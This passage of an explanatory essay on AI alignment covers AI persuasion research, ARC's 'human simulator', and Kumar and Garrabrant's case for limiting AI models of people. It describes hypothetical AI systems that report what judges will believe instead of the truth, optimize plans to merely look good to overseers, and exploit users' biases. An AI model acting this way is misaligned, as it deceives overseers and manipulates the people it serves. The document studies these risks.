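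The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. Researchers could test for exploitation directly by measuring people's biases and then giving the AI either the person's own results or a stranger's. If the AI persuaded people better with their own results, it would be using information about their biases. Asking people later whether they regretted their decisions would help show whether the AI had used that information against them.

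### Answers that satisfy a mistaken judge

Developers can create a similar problem without meaning to persuade anyone. Suppose they train a savings-management system to answer questions about the accounts, and human judges reward the answers they believe are correct. The system could learn to report what its own information indicates, or it could learn to predict what the judges will believe and report that. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, called the second kind of system a "human simulator" in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

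If the judges are right about 95 questions out of 100, truthful answers earn 95 rewards and the human simulator earns 100, so training would favour the simulator. If the judges make no mistakes during training, both strategies earn the same rewards, and training doesn't favour the truthful one. The two will differ later, when someone asks a question that people can't judge well. More careful judges therefore reduce the problem but may not remove it.

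A human simulator needs a good model of the judges, including their biases. If an impressive opening balance makes the judges overestimate later returns, the simulator will give the same overestimate. It reproduces their anchoring without sharing it, unlike a system that has picked up the bias from human feedback, but a user would see the same wrong answer from both.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe a closely related danger in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people would want after careful reflection from ways of finding that out, such as asking people whether they approve. An AI might design a transport system for a new city and present its plan with convincing arguments. If the AI has no model of people, a plan that looks good to them is fairly strong evidence that the plan is good. But the plan may look good because the AI used a detailed model of what people approve of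 to optimize it to look good.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare human evaluation of an AI system to an exam. A student who studies only past papers gets a mark that reflects how well they can pass exams rather than what they know about the subject. Similarly, a human judge provides a less independent check on a system as the system learns more about the judge. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. If developers keep rejecting plans that look wrong and adjusting the system, they may eventually end up with a system whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it occurs only when people inspect the results and not throughout the system's search for a plan.

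### Understanding a wish without acting on it

A system could also understand exactly what people want and have no tendency to provide it, like the paperclip maker in Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds*. A machine clever enough to be dangerous would probably realize, as people often object, that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. But this information would change its behaviour only if its goals already gave weight to what people meant, and those goals came from developers who understood much less than the finished machine does.

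The developers can't solve this by telling the machine to adopt good goals once it is clever enough to work out what they are. How the machine interprets that instruction, and whether it follows it, depend on the goals it already has. Similarly, a person can understand why a friend wants them to stop smoking and still not want to stop.

People first made this argument about machines whose goals programmers would have to write down before the machines understood anything. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about human wishes from text before developers train them to act as assistants, so developers can refer to those wishes in ordinary words instead of defining them in code. This makes the right goal easier to specify, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces a system with that goal. If the reward depends on human approval, a system that aims only for approval can earn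 at least as much reward as one that aims for what people want.

Sharing human biases wouldn't make an AI care about the people it understands either. Two people with the same aversion to losses can bargain ruthlessly with each other. An AI could weigh its own losses twice as heavily as its gains and give no weight to its user's losses.

### Designs that avoid models of people

Given these dangers, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that researchers work more on systems that model people as little as possible. This would make human checks more reliable and limit the damage from programming errors. If a mistake reversed a system's goal, for example, a system built to solve abstract puzzles would fail at puzzles, while one built around human preferences might work to frustrate those preferences. A good model of human psychology also makes it much easier to manipulate people, and Kumar and Garrabrant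 think a small change would be enough to turn a system with such a model into one that manipulates.

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives further reasons that depend on how detailed the models are. A system with an accurate record of human values could become a target for threats from others who want to influence it. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that simulates them might end up with parts that pursue their own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models add only a little to this last risk.

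They also describe major drawbacks to avoiding human models. It is hard to tell a system what to do without relying on its understanding of what people want, because written instructions nearly always leave something out. Even if a system were brilliant at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use those abilities well. Many tasks also contain information about people, even when nobody intends it. A transport plan depends on where people live and when they travel, and even a collection of puzzles contains clues about whoever wrote them. Systems that model people may also perform better, so developers who avoided such models could fall behind.

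Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their case is decisive. They conclude that developers should have AI systems model people either very well or not at all, and should choose early on. They expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learned from human text, so for them the choice has largely been made.

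A program that proves theorems may work nearly as well without knowledge of human biases, and its results may be easier to trust. An assistant that manages a client's money, however, has to model at least that client. It will misread the client's choices if its model leaves out their biases, but a model that includes those biases also gives it the information it needs to exploit the client.
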